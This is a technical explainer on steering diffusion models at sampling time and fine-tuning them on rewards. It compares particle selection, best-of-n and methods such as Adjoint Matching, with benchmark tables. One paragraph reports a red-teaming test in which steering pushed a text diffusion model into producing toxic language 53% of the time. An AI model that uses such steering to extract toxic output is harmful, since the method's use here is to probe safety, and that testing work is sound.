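| B | 0.9 | 6.05 | 54% | 2.2 |
| C | −0.5 | 0.37 | 3% | 0.1 |
| D | 0.6 | 3.32 | 30% | 1.2 |

A typical draw gives two copies of B, one each of A and D, and none of C. The sampler then continues with fresh noise.

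At the second check, suppose the copies of B score 1.0 and 0.7, D scores 1.1 and A scores 0.1. With the difference potential, D has a 50% chance of filling each place and the better copy of B has only a 22% chance, although their scores are almost the same. B's first 0.9 already counted when B was copied, so only the extra 0.1 counts now. With the max potential, the early score counts again, and the two copies of B together have a 56% chance of filling each place, compared with 35% under the difference potential.

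At λ = 10, the value used in the image experiments, B would have had a 95% chance of filling each place at the first check, and all four survivors would have been copies of B 82% of the time. The effective sample size, a standard measure of this concentration, is 1 divided by the sum of the squared probabilities. It is 2.5 at λ = 2 but only 1.1 at λ = 10, where the four particles would be equivalent to little more than one.

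### A small steered model against a larger fine-tuned one

Singhal and colleagues compared steering with publicly available fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion. Their main measure was GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check whether an image contains the right objects in the right numbers, colors and positions. For best-of-4 and steering, the table shows the score of the image with the highest ImageReward.

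| Base model | Parameters | One image | Fine-tuned, one image | Best-of-4 | Steered, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.4 | 0.86B | 0.441 | 0.437 (DDPO) | 0.546 | 0.549 |
| SD 1.5 | 0.86B | 0.448 | 0.467 (DPO) | 0.524 | 0.546 |
| SD 2.1 | 0.87B | 0.510 | – | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| SDXL | 2.6B | 0.557 | 0.581 (DPO) | 0.635 | 0.649 |

DDPO is a reinforcement-learning method, and DPO trains directly on pairs of images that people have compared. SD 2.1 beat the fine-tuned SDXL, a model three times its size, scoring 0.599 with three particles and 0.629 with four, against 0.581 for SDXL. Singhal and colleagues also report that two particles were enough for a base model to beat the fine-tuned versions, and that the small steered models used fewer FLOPs (arithmetic operations) than the large model.

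The claim about speed is weaker. The paper reports 9.1 seconds for the steered SD 2.1 and 11.5 seconds for SDXL, but the steered model ran on two A100 GPUs in parallel. On a single GPU, it took 17.4 seconds.

Across the four base models, plain best-of-4 achieved between 77% and 97% of the improvement from steering. On SD 2.1, it scored 0.617 and took 15.6 seconds. Midway selection raised the score by 0.012 and took 1.8 seconds longer.

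Midway selection helps much more when high-reward samples are rare. In a red-teaming test, which deliberately looks for harmful outputs, Singhal and colleagues steered a text diffusion model toward toxic language. The base model produced toxic text 0.3% of the time, compared with 3.7% for best-of-8 and 53% for steering with eight particles. A second classifier, not used for steering, put the rates at 11% for best-of-8 and 48% for steering. Steering selects among the particles 50 times, so they can become a little more toxic each round, whereas best-of-8 needs a complete toxic text to turn up by chance.

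### Is the comparison fair?

The fine-tuned models were trained toward different goals. The DPO models trained on Pick-a-Pic V2, which *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) describes as pairwise preferences between generated images. People choosing between two images may care more about how the images look than about whether they show exactly three cups. The DDPO model trained on prompt alignment, with the vision-language model LLaVA as the judge. In one version of such a reward, from *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (2024), the judge describes the image and the reward measures how closely the description matches the prompt. Prompt alignment is closer to what GenEval measures, yet the DDPO model scored slightly below its base model.

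Steering used ImageReward as its reward, and neither fine-tuned model was trained on it, so the steered SD 2.1's higher ImageReward score (1.01, compared with 0.86 for the fine-tuned SDXL) is weak evidence that its images are better. The order is reversed on HPS, another network trained on human preferences, where the steered SD 2.1 scored 0.268, the unmodified SDXL 0.289 and the fine-tuned SDXL 0.296. The smaller model's advantage is therefore mainly in following the prompt.

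The steered model also got four attempts and the fine-tuned model only one. Giving both four particles changes the result. On GenEval, the fine-tuned SDXL scored 0.676 and the steered base model 0.649, while the fine-tuned SD 1.5 scored 0.575 and its steered base model 0.546. Fine-tuning raised scores at least as much with steering as without it, so the two methods work well together.

Averaging the scores of all four particles, rather than taking the best, still gives little indication of what four independent images would score. The average is taken after several rounds of selection, when the remaining particles often derive from the same earlier one. For SD 2.1 with the max potential, it was 0.616, barely below the best particle's 0.629.

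In a stricter test, *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared selecting among images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with drawing a single image from a version fine-tuned by reinforcement learning on GenEval's own detector. The fine-tuning had raised the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95. For each of 398 new prompts in the style of GenEval, the base model drew 16 images, and a vision-language model picked the one it rated most likely to match the prompt. Human labelers judged 70.4% of those picks correct, compared with 75.9% of single images from the fine-tuned model. A repeat with new images found a similar gap of 6.5 points.

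Almost all of the gap came from prompts that specify a position, such as one object to the left of another:

- On the other four-fifths of the prompts, best-of-16 was about level with one fine-tuned image. When a person did the picking, three base images were enough.
- On position prompts, a person found a correct image among eight base images only 52% of the time. A single fine-tuned image was correct 92% of the time.
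- The fine-tuned model solved 20 prompts that the base model failed in 128 attempts. With 1,024 attempts the base model solved half of them. The unsolved ones included a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza.

Singhal and colleagues show that four attempts with a relevant reward beat one attempt from a model trained for something else, but not that selection beats fine-tuning in general. Bhatnagar tested best-of-n and not particles, so selecting midway through sampling might close some of the gap on position prompts, but only if the requested layout appears in some of the samples.

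The quality of the selected image also depends on the picker. According to the study's automatic judges, the 16 images included a correct one for 76% of the prompts, but the picker chose a correct one for only 59%. Its mistakes are also hard for similar models to detect. A vision-language judge from another model family approved 35% of the wrong best-of-16 picks, compared with 19% of the wrong fine-tuned images. Selection thus has its own form of reward over-optimization, because it partly favors images whose flaws the picker misses.

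### Rewards that return only a score

Selection suits the non-differentiable rewards that are common in molecular design. Uehara and colleagues give the example of docking programs, which simulate how a molecule fits into a protein, often in software that provides no gradient. Decision-tree models such as XGBoost are another example, because their output changes in jumps and so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

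*Inference-Time Steering Across Scaffolds and Epitopes for Sample-Efficient De Novo Nanobody Design* (2026) selects among partial samples to design nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. The reward is ipTM, a structure-prediction model's confidence score for how two molecules fit together. Selecting by ipTM does not require backpropagating through the structure predictor.

The reward can also come from a model hosted on someone else's computer. In *Training-Free Diffusion Model Alignment with Sampling Demons*, Yeh, Lee and Chen (2025) used Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 as rewards through their public interfaces. Their method draws several candidate noises at each step and predicts the finished image each would lead to. It then blends the noises, with positive weights for those that score above average and negative weights for the rest. In the experiment with hosted models, the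 vision-language model was given a role, such as a journalist looking for a picture to go with an article, and chose between predicted images. Of the 16 resulting images, 14 had higher PickScores than the unguided ones.

One of the researchers also took the place of the reward function, repeatedly choosing from 16 candidates to match a photograph of a cat. Measured similarity to the photograph rose from about 0.6 to 0.71.

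With 16 candidates at each of 64 steps, the method makes about 1,000 reward queries and takes 19 minutes per image on SD 1.4. With the LAION aesthetic predictor as the reward, it reached a score of 7.4, compared with about 6.5 for best-of-n after 800 queries. Making this many queries to a commercial service would be slow and expensive. Feynman-Kac steering with five checks and four particles is far more practical for a remote scorer.

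### What each method needs access to

| Method | Access to the model | Access to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Finished outputs | Scores of finished outputs, or just a choice of the best |
| Particle selection | Intermediate states, and the ability to copy and resume them | Scores of predicted clean samples |
| Gradient guidance | Intermediate states and usually a backward pass through the network | Gradients |
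| Fine-tuning | Weights, during training | Scores, gradients or preference data, during training |

Neither best-of-n nor particle selection needs access to the model's weights, but particle selection requires control of the sampler. A customer of a hosted model that returns only finished images is therefore limited to best-of-n and pays for every discarded image.

The host could provide that control without sharing the model's weights, and the customer would not have to share its scorer. The host would run the particles on its own machines, send the predicted clean samples to the customer's scoring service at each check, and resample according to the scores. With the schedule from the image experiments, this would take five exchanges per image. A drug company with a valuable predictor of binding affinity could use another firm's protein model this way.

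The host would still learn a little about the reward, because each exchange gives it four samples with their scores, and enough such pairs could train an imitation of the scorer. The reward owner can reveal less by doing the draw itself and returning only the number of copies of each particle. With four particles, the host then receives one of only 35 possible answers instead of four precise scores. The owner still can't hide its goal from a host that examines which samples survive, and the owner sees the host's unfinished samples.

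This arrangement also lets both sides change the result. The reward owner can fix a flaw in the scorer, which affects the next image, or withdraw the service. The host still controls λ and the number of particles. In the experiments by Singhal and colleagues, one team controlled all of this because the Stable Diffusion weights and ImageReward were both public.

### When fine-tuning pays for itself

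Selection adds a cost to every sample, while fine-tuning costs a lot once and nothing afterwards. The break-even count is

training cost / (cost of a guided sample − cost of an ordinary sample).

In Bhatnagar's tests on an A100, an ordinary image took 1.75 seconds and best-of-16 took 28.7, about 27 seconds more. At that rate, 1,000 GPU-hours of training equals the extra time best-of-16 spends on about 134,000 images. The study's fine-tuned model needed about 2,000 GPU-hours, so it saves time overall only after about 267,000 images. A newer training method that needs about 90 hours on faster H100 GPUs would reach that point at around 36,000.

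The same calculation applies to the Stable Diffusion comparison. *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) puts DPO training for SDXL at about 976 hours on A800 GPUs, which are similar to A100s. Steering SDXL with four particles adds 32 seconds per image, so the added time equals the training time after about 110,000 images. *Self-NPO* (2025) gives a lower figure of 384 A100 hours for the official DPO weights, which would reduce the count to about 43,000. Generating an image with steered SD 2.1, a smaller model, takes only 5.9 seconds longer than with ordinary SDXL on one GPU, so the added time would take almost 600,000 images to reach 976 hours.

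These calculations compare compute but leave out differences in quality between the methods. They also assume that the reward stays the same. A company that changes its reward every month has to generate the break-even number of samples each month for fine-tuning to save compute. A research group that needs 500 protein designs will fall far short of that number, but a popular image service could pass it in a day, which would be a good reason to fine-tune or to copy the guided behavior into the weights.

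### Refinements from 2025 and 2026

Selection can only choose among the particles that the base model happens to produce. To address this, *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns an approximate look-ahead value and uses it to shift each sampling step toward promising states before selection. With the exact look-ahead value, all the particles would have equal weights and resampling would be unnecessary. The method learns from its own weighted runs, and it limits the size of each update because early estimates are noisy. With the same amount of sampling, it got higher rewards than other sampling-time methods on both text and images. It needs a training phase for each reward, but the base model's weights stay the same.

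Better scores for partial samples help even when the sampling steps stay the same. In the toxicity test, Singhal and colleagues used a learned estimate instead of the usual one for one text model, and the success rate with eight particles rose from 25% to 39%. For another model, they scored 16 possible completions of each unfinished text instead of four, and the rate rose from 53% to 65%.

*Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models* (Goyal, Singh and Jamali-Rad, 2025) combines selection with reward gradients. With four samples, the combined method raised the aesthetic score of SD 1.5 by 60%, while selection alone raised it by 19% with 40 samples and took about five times as long. Its images also drifted considerably further from the base model's, so part of the gain comes from stronger steering. With PickScore as the reward, however, the combined method got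 higher rewards with less drift. Adding gradients gives up the main convenience of selection, because the reward has to be differentiable or its gradient has to be estimated from many scores.

Copying also makes the particles alike. In the tests by Singhal and colleagues with the difference potential, a measure of variety among four SD 2.1 images fell from 0.29 for independent samples to 0.11 at λ = 10. At λ = 2 it was 0.22, and the average GenEval score was only slightly lower (0.559 instead of 0.578), so a user who wants varied images may do better with a small λ. There are several other remedies:

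- *FUSE* (2026), a method for inferring the parameters of scientific simulations, adds fresh noise after copying. More noise restores more variety but weakens the concentration on good samples.
- *Multi-property Feynman-Kac Steering of Crystal Diffusion Models* (2026) hides parts of the crystals' compositions again during generation, so that copies can end up with different elements.
- The nanobody study found that designs became more alike within a run but that separate runs reached distinct structures. Several small runs may therefore be better than one large one.

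Separate runs also help settle a disagreement about SVDD, an earlier method that draws several candidates for a sample's next step and keeps one. Singhal and colleagues say it reduces diversity, because all k particles become copies of the survivor. Uehara and colleagues recommend it over particle methods for large λ, because the particle methods tend to collapse. Both can be right, because each group of candidates continues from a single survivor, but separate groups never copy from each other, so a batch of samples from different groups stays varied. However, a group with a bad start can't be replaced by a copy from a better one.

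With few particles, one unusually large weight can also dominate the population. *Specificity-Aware Diffusion Steering via Variance-Reduced Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), which uses eight particles, limits how far the terms in the weights can be from the median. It resamples only when the effective sample size is below 30% of the number of particles and at least ten steps have passed since the last resampling.

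*Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (Liang and Yu, 2026) addresses the worst outputs. A method with a good average reward can still produce an occasional unstable molecule or dangerous robot movement. Liang and Yu modify the reward so that results worse than a threshold count extra, and search for the threshold that best balances the average against the worst cases. Existing selection methods can use the modified reward without other changes. In tests with Stable Diffusion, the worst results improved while the average stayed competitive.

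*Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (Mattar and Freedman, 2026) extends the weights to combinations of several diffusion models, for example to draw samples that are likely under one model and unlikely under another. A reward can also be included. Simply combining the models' scores gives the wrong distribution, and the weights correct the error. The experiments cover only Gaussian distributions and MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits.

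## Training the reward into the weights, and which samplers inherit it

Users often run a reward-fine-tuned model with a different sampler from the one used in training. Training usually needs a stochastic sampler, because random variation between runs makes it possible to find which changes raise the reward. Users mostly prefer a deterministic sampler, which gives good images in fewer steps. The choice hardly matters for the base model, since both samplers approximate the same distribution, but fine-tuning can make their distributions differ.

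*Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues at Meta, 2024) derives how much noise training must use to preserve the agreement, and builds a training method on that result. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (Sheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of changing the sampler after a different kind of fine-tuning.

### Two earlier methods

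DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization) is a form of reinforcement learning. It treats each denoising step as an action that the sampler draws from a bell curve, with the network choosing the center of the curve. The reward arrives only after the last step. Training then makes the steps that led to high-scoring images more probable, by following the gradient

E[ r(x_0) · Σ ∇ log p(next sample | current sample) ],

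where the sum runs over the steps and the gradient is with respect to the weights. DDPO needs scores but no reward gradients, so it works with any reward. It does need a stochastic sampler, because a deterministic step has no probability to adjust.

*Reward Score Matching* connects this update to the look-ahead value. Multiplying the final reward by the random noise from one step and averaging over many runs gives an unbiased but very noisy estimate of the gradient the network should learn. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026) say in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* that nearly half of the updates to individual steps may lower the reward, even though the average update raises it.

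DRaFT instead updates the weights by backpropagating the gradient of the final reward through the sampling steps. Backpropagating through every step takes a lot of memory, so DRaFT-K uses only the last K steps, and DRaFT-1 only the final one.

In their basic forms, both methods maximize the reward without penalizing departures from the base model. They therefore don't train the model to sample from the tilted distribution, and the developer has to stop training before the images deteriorate.

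### How the starting noise biases training

The obvious repair is to charge for drift, as the tilted distribution's own objective does. A sampler produces a whole path from noise to image, so the usual version charges for changes to the path:

maximize λE[r(x_0)] − KL(new paths ‖ base paths).

Both samplers draw their starting noise z from the same Gaussian. Training can change where each start leads but not how often the sampler draws it. The best possible result, for each start separately, is

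p_new(x_0 | z) = p_base(x_0 | z) · exp(λ r(x_0)) / E[exp(λ r(x_0)) | z].

The numerator is the tilt the developer wants, but the denominator depends on the starting noise z. If a start usually leads to good images, its denominator is large, and each of its images gets a smaller boost than an equally good image from a bad start. Averaging over all the starts therefore doesn't give the tilted distribution. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call this the initial value function bias, because the logarithm of the denominator is the look-ahead value of the starting noise.

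The bias is easy to calculate in the running example, with base model N(0,1), reward −(x−1)²/2 and λ = 1. Suppose the starting noise determines some share of the variance in the base sampler's output and fresh noise supplies the rest:

| Share of variance from the starting noise | Distribution after training |
|---|---|
| 0% | N(0.50, 0.50), the tilted distribution |
| 50% | N(0.33, 0.56) |
| 90% | N(0.09, 0.83) |
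| 100% | N(0, 1), the base model |

The sampler in the last row is deterministic. Each starting point leads to one image, so the numerator and denominator contain the same exponential, which cancels. Perfect training under this objective therefore changes nothing, however large λ is.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues point out that language models don't have this problem because they don't generate text from starting noise. This helps explain why the KL penalty is standard for language models but had seldom been used in diffusion fine-tuning. Earlier researchers had proposed training a second model to choose better starting noise. This removes the bias, but developers have to train the second model and users have to run it.

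### Making the sampler forget

The bias disappears if the starting noise and the finished image are independent. The denominator is then the same for every starting noise, so dividing by it doesn't change the relative odds of different images. A noise schedule with this property is called memoryless.

In the earlier sampler rule, where η sets the amount of fresh noise, η = 1 is memoryless if the run is long enough. This is the DDPM setting, so the fix for a standard diffusion model is to train it with DDPM, an old and rather slow sampler.

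Flow-matching models need a conversion. If x_t consists of (1−t) parts clean image and t parts noise, the memoryless schedule adds noise at the rate

σ = √(2t/(1−t)).

The noise rate is infinite at pure noise and falls to zero at the clean image. The high early rate removes the image's dependence on the starting point, and the later decrease lets the image settle.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues tested how much the schedule matters by training their image model a second time with a constant σ = 1. When they sampled each model with the noise schedule used in its training, the constant-schedule model averaged an ImageReward of 0.009, compared with 0.882 for the memoryless one. They attribute the difference to the bias.

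### Why one schedule works for every sampler

Being memoryless guarantees the tilted distribution only for the sampler used in training, not for other samplers. Any constant η greater than zero becomes memoryless over a long run, but only with η = 1 can the user switch samplers after training and still get the tilted distribution.

That is the content of Theorem 1 in *Adjoint Matching*. If fine-tuning with the path penalty is to give the tilted distribution under every later choice of sampling noise, it must use the schedule that corresponds to η = 1. The theorem makes several assumptions:

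- The base model has learned its scores perfectly.
- The starting noise is Gaussian, x_t is a weighted sum of noise and clean data, and the amount of fresh noise depends only on time.
- The sampler takes infinitely small steps.
- Training reaches the exact optimum.

η = 1 is special because of the difference between marginals and transitions. The look-ahead value that corrects the base score averages over the clean samples that could have produced x_t through noising, whereas training averages over the samples that the training sampler generates from x_t. The two averages agree only at η = 1, because only that sampler follows the noising process exactly in reverse.

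With η = 1, then, the trained network outputs a true score, and any sampler can use a true score. At another η, perfect training gives

base score + [2η²/(1+η²)] · gradient of the training sampler's own look-ahead value.

This is the right correction for the sampler that produced it and the wrong one for the others. In the running example with λ = 1 and a long run, the results are as follows:

| Training noise η | Same sampler after training | Deterministic sampler after training | Expected reward, deterministic |
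|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | N(0.50, 0.50) | N(0.70, 0.33) | −0.21 |
| 1.0 | N(0.50, 0.50) | N(0.50, 0.50) | −0.38 |
| 1.2 | N(0.50, 0.50) | N(0.43, 0.57) | −0.45 |

Too little training noise makes the deterministic sampler overshoot, so its samples have a higher reward and too little variety. Too much noise has the opposite effect. The errors are moderate here, so a developer who trains at η = 1.2 loses only some accuracy.

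### The training loop

Adjoint Matching turns this theory into a regression problem. Each update has four parts:

1. **Generate.** Run the current model with the memoryless schedule and store every noisy sample along the way.
2. **Score.** Compute λ times the reward's gradient at the finished image, and call this g.
3. **Carry the gradient back.** Move backward along the stored path. At each step, multiply g by the derivatives of the *base* model's sampler step, which gives the effect that a small change at that point would have had on the final reward.
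4. **Regress.** Adjust the weights to reduce the squared error ‖new score(x_t) − base score(x_t) − g_t‖² at the stored samples.

Adjoint Matching takes its name from control theory, where the gradient carried backward is called the adjoint. The standard adjoint method would also differentiate through the new model's corrections and the penalty on them. Adjoint Matching drops these extra terms, which Domingo-Enrich and colleagues show average to zero at the optimum. This cuts the time per update from 204 seconds to 156. It also trains much better. After roughly equal total time, Adjoint Matching reached an ImageReward of 0.78 with deterministic sampling, while the standard version reached −0.25.

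It may seem odd that regressing on reward gradients could give the exact correction, when guidance with reward gradients gives a biased one. The running example shows how. The gradient at a finished sample is λ(1−x_0), and carrying it back to noise level t multiplies it by α. In the first update, the paths come from the base model, where x_0 averages αx_t. The regression target therefore averages λα(1−αx_t), which is exactly the shortcut that gradient guidance uses. But then the model changes, its samples move closer to 1, and the gradients at those samples shrink. When the process settles, the average is

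λα(1−αx_t) / (1+λβ²),

which is the exact term. Guidance has to make do with the first estimate, whereas training can correct it by looking at the new model's own samples.

The experiments depart from the theory in a few sensible ways, so the guarantee covers an idealized version of the method. The exact schedule calls for infinite noise at the start, which a computer can't add, so the team offset the schedule slightly there. They also kept some noise at the end, where the exact schedule has none, because this made training much faster. For each path of 40 steps, they trained on the last ten steps and ten random earlier ones. They also capped the loss, and about three-quarters of the terms from the early steps exceeded the cap and so contributed nothing to the update.

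### The text-to-image test

The base model was Meta's flow-matching model, which generates 512×512 images. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues used ImageReward as the reward. They ran the fine-tuning three times for each setting, each time with a different random set of 40,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts. One run of 1,000 updates took about 43 hours on two A100 GPUs.

The table shows averages over the three runs, with 40 sampling steps and no classifier-free guidance. ClipScore measures how well an image matches its prompt. Training did not use PickScore or HPS v2. Diversity is the average difference between images from the same prompt, as measured by the DreamSim network.

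| Model | Sampler | ImageReward | ClipScore | PickScore | HPS v2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Deterministic | −0.92 | 28.32 | 18.15 | 17.89 | 56.53 |
| Base | Stochastic | −1.38 | 24.15 | 17.25 | 16.19 | 53.60 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 1,000 | Deterministic | 0.45 | 31.41 | 19.57 | 23.29 | 43.10 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 1,000 | Stochastic | 0.55 | 30.36 | 19.29 | 24.12 | 40.89 |
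| Adjoint Matching, λ = 12,500 | Deterministic | 0.78 | 31.65 | 19.76 | 24.49 | 37.24 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 12,500 | Stochastic | 0.88 | 30.62 | 19.50 | 24.95 | 34.50 |
| DRaFT-1 | Deterministic | 1.25 | 30.95 | 19.37 | 24.37 | 27.39 |
| DRaFT-1 | Stochastic | 1.36 | 30.18 | 19.38 | 24.61 | 25.54 |

For Adjoint Matching, both rows at a given λ come from the same weights, trained with heavy noise. The deterministic sampler kept nearly all of the improvement and had a higher ClipScore and PickScore than the noisy one. But the two DRaFT-1 rows come from separate models, each trained with the sampler it was tested on.

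ClipScore rises by 3.3 points with the deterministic sampler and 6.5 with the stochastic one, but the second gain is inflated because the base model scores low with the stochastic sampler at 40 steps, which are too few for so much noise. At 200 steps, the base model has almost the same ImageReward with both samplers, −0.87 and −0.85, as the theory predicts.

After fine-tuning, the deterministic and stochastic samplers still differ somewhat, even with 200 steps. At λ = 12,500, ImageReward is 0.77 with the deterministic sampler and 0.87 with the stochastic one. This gap is not large compared with the standard errors of about 0.05, but the stochastic sampler leads by about 0.1 at all three values of λ tested. So the transfer is very good, though probably not perfect.

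One likely reason is that training stopped far from the optimum. At λ = 12,500, the exact tilted distribution would multiply an image's odds by about 270,000 for an extra 0.001 points of ImageReward, so practically every sample would be among the highest-scoring images the base model can produce. An average of 0.78 is far below that level, given that DRaFT-1 reached 1.25. The scores were also still climbing, as the same setup had reached only 0.22 after 250 updates. In these experiments, λ and the length of training together determined how far the model moved, so λ = 12,500 does not precisely describe the result.

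The deterministic sampler is the better choice for fast sampling. At ten steps, it still reached an ImageReward of 0.61, while the stochastic sampler fell to −2.10, below the base model's usual score.

### Lost variety

Fine-tuning at λ = 12,500 cut diversity from 56.53 to 37.24 with the deterministic sampler, a drop of about a third. The drop was about a quarter at λ = 1,000 and about half for DRaFT-1.

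Some loss of diversity is intended, since the tilted distribution favors a subset of the base model's images. The diversity score can't distinguish this loss from collapse, in which the model drops images that would have earned just as high a reward.

Adjoint Matching looks much better than DRaFT-1 in the table, but DRaFT-1 also pushed the reward higher. The fairer comparison uses an earlier stage of DRaFT-1, after 1,000 of its 4,000 updates:

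| Model | Sampler | ImageReward | ClipScore | HPS v2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 2,500 | Deterministic | 0.67 | 31.64 | 24.12 | 39.88 |
| DRaFT-1, 1,000 updates | Deterministic | 0.63 | 30.48 | 21.92 | 38.52 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 12,500 | Stochastic | 0.88 | 30.62 | 24.95 | 34.50 |
| DRaFT-1, 1,000 updates | Stochastic | 0.91 | 29.80 | 23.63 | 35.21 |

At about the same ImageReward score, Adjoint Matching and the shorter DRaFT-1 runs differ in diversity by less than the margin of error. Adjoint Matching still scores higher on ClipScore and HPS v2, which it was not optimizing. This suggests that it exploits flaws in the reward less, which is arguably a more useful advantage than greater diversity. However, the shorter DRaFT-1 runs took less than a quarter of the time.

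Classifier-free guidance narrows the outputs further. With λ = 12,500 and deterministic sampling, a guidance weight of ω = 2 raised ClipScore from 31.65 to 33.10 but cut diversity from 37.24 to 28.86, and at ω = 5 diversity was 23.48. Theorem 1 does not cover classifier-free guidance, because the extrapolated output is not a true score. Anyone choosing λ should therefore test the model at the guidance weight its users will apply.

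### A test of changing the sampler

Sheng and colleagues studied the common practice of training with noise and sampling without it. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DDPO for 200 training steps, using ImageReward as the reward, and then tested each model with both noisy and noise-free samplers. The base model scored 0.32.

| Training noise η | Deterministic sampler | Stochastic sampler |
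|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 1.2 | 0.92 | 1.03 |
| 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.91 |

The deterministic sampler inherited most of the gain each time, but the stochastic sampler always scored higher. Training at η = 1.2 gave the best result with either sampler. More noise lets training explore a wider range of images, which probably helps early on, but the benefit was gone at η = 1.5.

Sheng and colleagues argue that the two samplers' output distributions need not coincide after fine-tuning, whereas Theorem 1 describes a case in which they do. The results differ because the penalties differ. They analyze an objective that penalizes only changes to the finished samples. With a given sampler, many networks can produce the same finished samples, since an error at one noise level can offset an error at another. The objective therefore does not select the network that outputs true scores. The objective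 in *Adjoint Matching* penalizes changes to the whole path. It has a single optimum, and at η = 1 that optimum is a true score.

The theorem also doesn't cover the experiments, because DDPO's objective has no KL penalty and two of the three noise levels differ from 1. In the toy calculation above, which has a path penalty and η = 1.2, the deterministic sampler's reward is slightly lower than the stochastic sampler's. This difference is at least in the same direction as in the image experiments.

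But much of the measured gap may not come from fine-tuning. In a longer run with PickScore as the reward and η = 1.2, the stochastic sampler led by 0.160 points of ImageReward before training began. That initial gap would be zero with an exact score function and tiny steps, but the run used 50 steps and a classifier-free guidance weight of 5, both of which can make the samplers' outputs differ.

That gap fell to 0.006 after 1,200 training steps, then jumped to 0.564 at step 1,476, when the reward collapsed. Sheng and colleagues conclude that gaps narrow as training improves the images. This holds for ImageReward and the aesthetic score, but not clearly for PickScore, the reward they were training on. Its gap was 0.115 before training, 0.129 at step 1,200 and 0.090 at step 1,400. A sudden widening could still be a useful warning sign, because developers can measure the gap by generating images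 from the same prompts with both samplers.

The paper also proves that the gap vanishes over long runs in some simple Gaussian models. In the variance-preserving case, which matches the notation used here, training can only add a multiple of α to the score, which shifts the mean. Every such network outputs the true score of some shifted Gaussian, so the samplers agree almost by construction. Real fine-tuning has no such restriction. For general networks, the paper proves only an upper bound on the gap, and that bound grows in proportion to η² once η exceeds 1.

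### Training for the deterministic sampler

If users will only run a deterministic sampler, the developer can train for that sampler directly and ignore the others. Two papers from 2026 do this in different ways.

Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching*, run the ordinary deterministic sampler, carry the reward's gradient back along its path, and train the network toward the result. This avoids the very large early noise of the memoryless schedule. The earlier conclusion that noise-free training changes nothing does not apply, because the method uses a different penalty. A KL penalty would be infinite for any change to a deterministic path, so Guo and colleagues instead penalize the size of each change to the network's output, using its square or fourth power, for example.

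The paper states that the method does not give the tilted distribution. In the running example with a squared penalty, λ = 1 and FLUX-style mixing of noise and data, the exact solution is N(0.61, 0.15), while the tilted distribution is N(0.50, 0.50). The method's samples are therefore closer to the reward's peak but far less varied than samples from the tilted distribution. How much variety is lost depends on the penalty and the reward strength, and the paper reports better diversity than competing methods on its two image models.

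The last few steps influence the reward most, so the method carries the gradient back through only those. On FLUX.2-klein, this cut the time per update from 345 seconds to 32. The same truncation works with a stochastic sampler. On SiT-XL/2, a model that generates images of ImageNet's thousand categories, stochastic Adjoint Matching over the last ten steps raised the HPS v2 score from 0.183 to 0.319, compared with 0.296 for DRaFT-1.

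McAllister and colleagues, from UC Berkeley and NVIDIA, need only reward scores. They generate two images from the same starting noise, adding a little fresh noise along the way so that details differ. Multiplying the difference between the images by the difference in their rewards gives a direction toward the higher-reward image. Training then shifts every step of both sampling paths in that direction.

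This assumes that a change to a half-finished image has a similar effect on the final image. The paper acknowledges counterexamples but argues that the assumption is close enough for images. It mainly compares the new method with Flow-GRPO, a relative of DDPO for flow-matching models. Flow-GRPO generates a group of images for each prompt and reinforces the random steps that produced images scoring above the group's average. The new method learned faster than Flow-GRPO, reached higher rewards and produced fewer artifacts.

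McAllister and colleagues state their goal as maximizing the average reward under deterministic sampling, with no KL term. They limit how far each batch of updates can move the network, but not how far it can drift from the base model over many batches. With enough training, the objective favors whatever scores highest, so the developer must again decide when to stop.

### Better noise during training

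The other approach keeps the stochastic sampler and improves it. Reinforcement learning needs so many images that developers typically train with only 6 to 30 sampling steps, and a simple stochastic sampler works badly with so few.

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRECISE*, trace the problem to the sampler treating the network's output as fixed throughout a step. The sampler calls the network once, then moves the sample and adds noise. But the added noise changes the sample, and so would change the network's output. The resulting sample is too noisy for the next noise level, even if the network is perfect.

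Their formula for the simplest case, in which all the training data is a single image, shows how large the noise error can be. With the memoryless schedule and ten steps, a step that starts at t = 0.9 should produce a sample containing 0.8 parts noise, but the sample contains about 1.36. With 40 steps, it should contain 0.875 and contains about 0.92. This fits the collapse of Adjoint Matching's stochastic sampler at ten steps, since the network then receives far more noise than the noise level implies.

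PRECISE instead assumes that the predicted clean image stays fixed during a step. This is more reasonable, because predicting the clean image means ignoring noise, and it lets the sampler solve the rest of the step exactly. In tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.2-klein, Zou and colleagues matched earlier samplers' best results on the optimized rewards with 13–53% less training time.

They also arrive at nearly the same noise schedule as *Adjoint Matching* by a different argument. They choose the noise so that the extra denoising it requires stays proportional to the denoising the sampler already does. This makes the noise a multiple of √(t/(1−t)). Multipliers around √2 worked well in practice, and √2 gives the memoryless schedule. Flow-GRPO uses the same formula with a multiplier of 0.7, which adds about half as much noise. This corresponds to η = 0.5 in the toy table, where the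 deterministic sampler overshoots, though that table assumes a path penalty and complete training.

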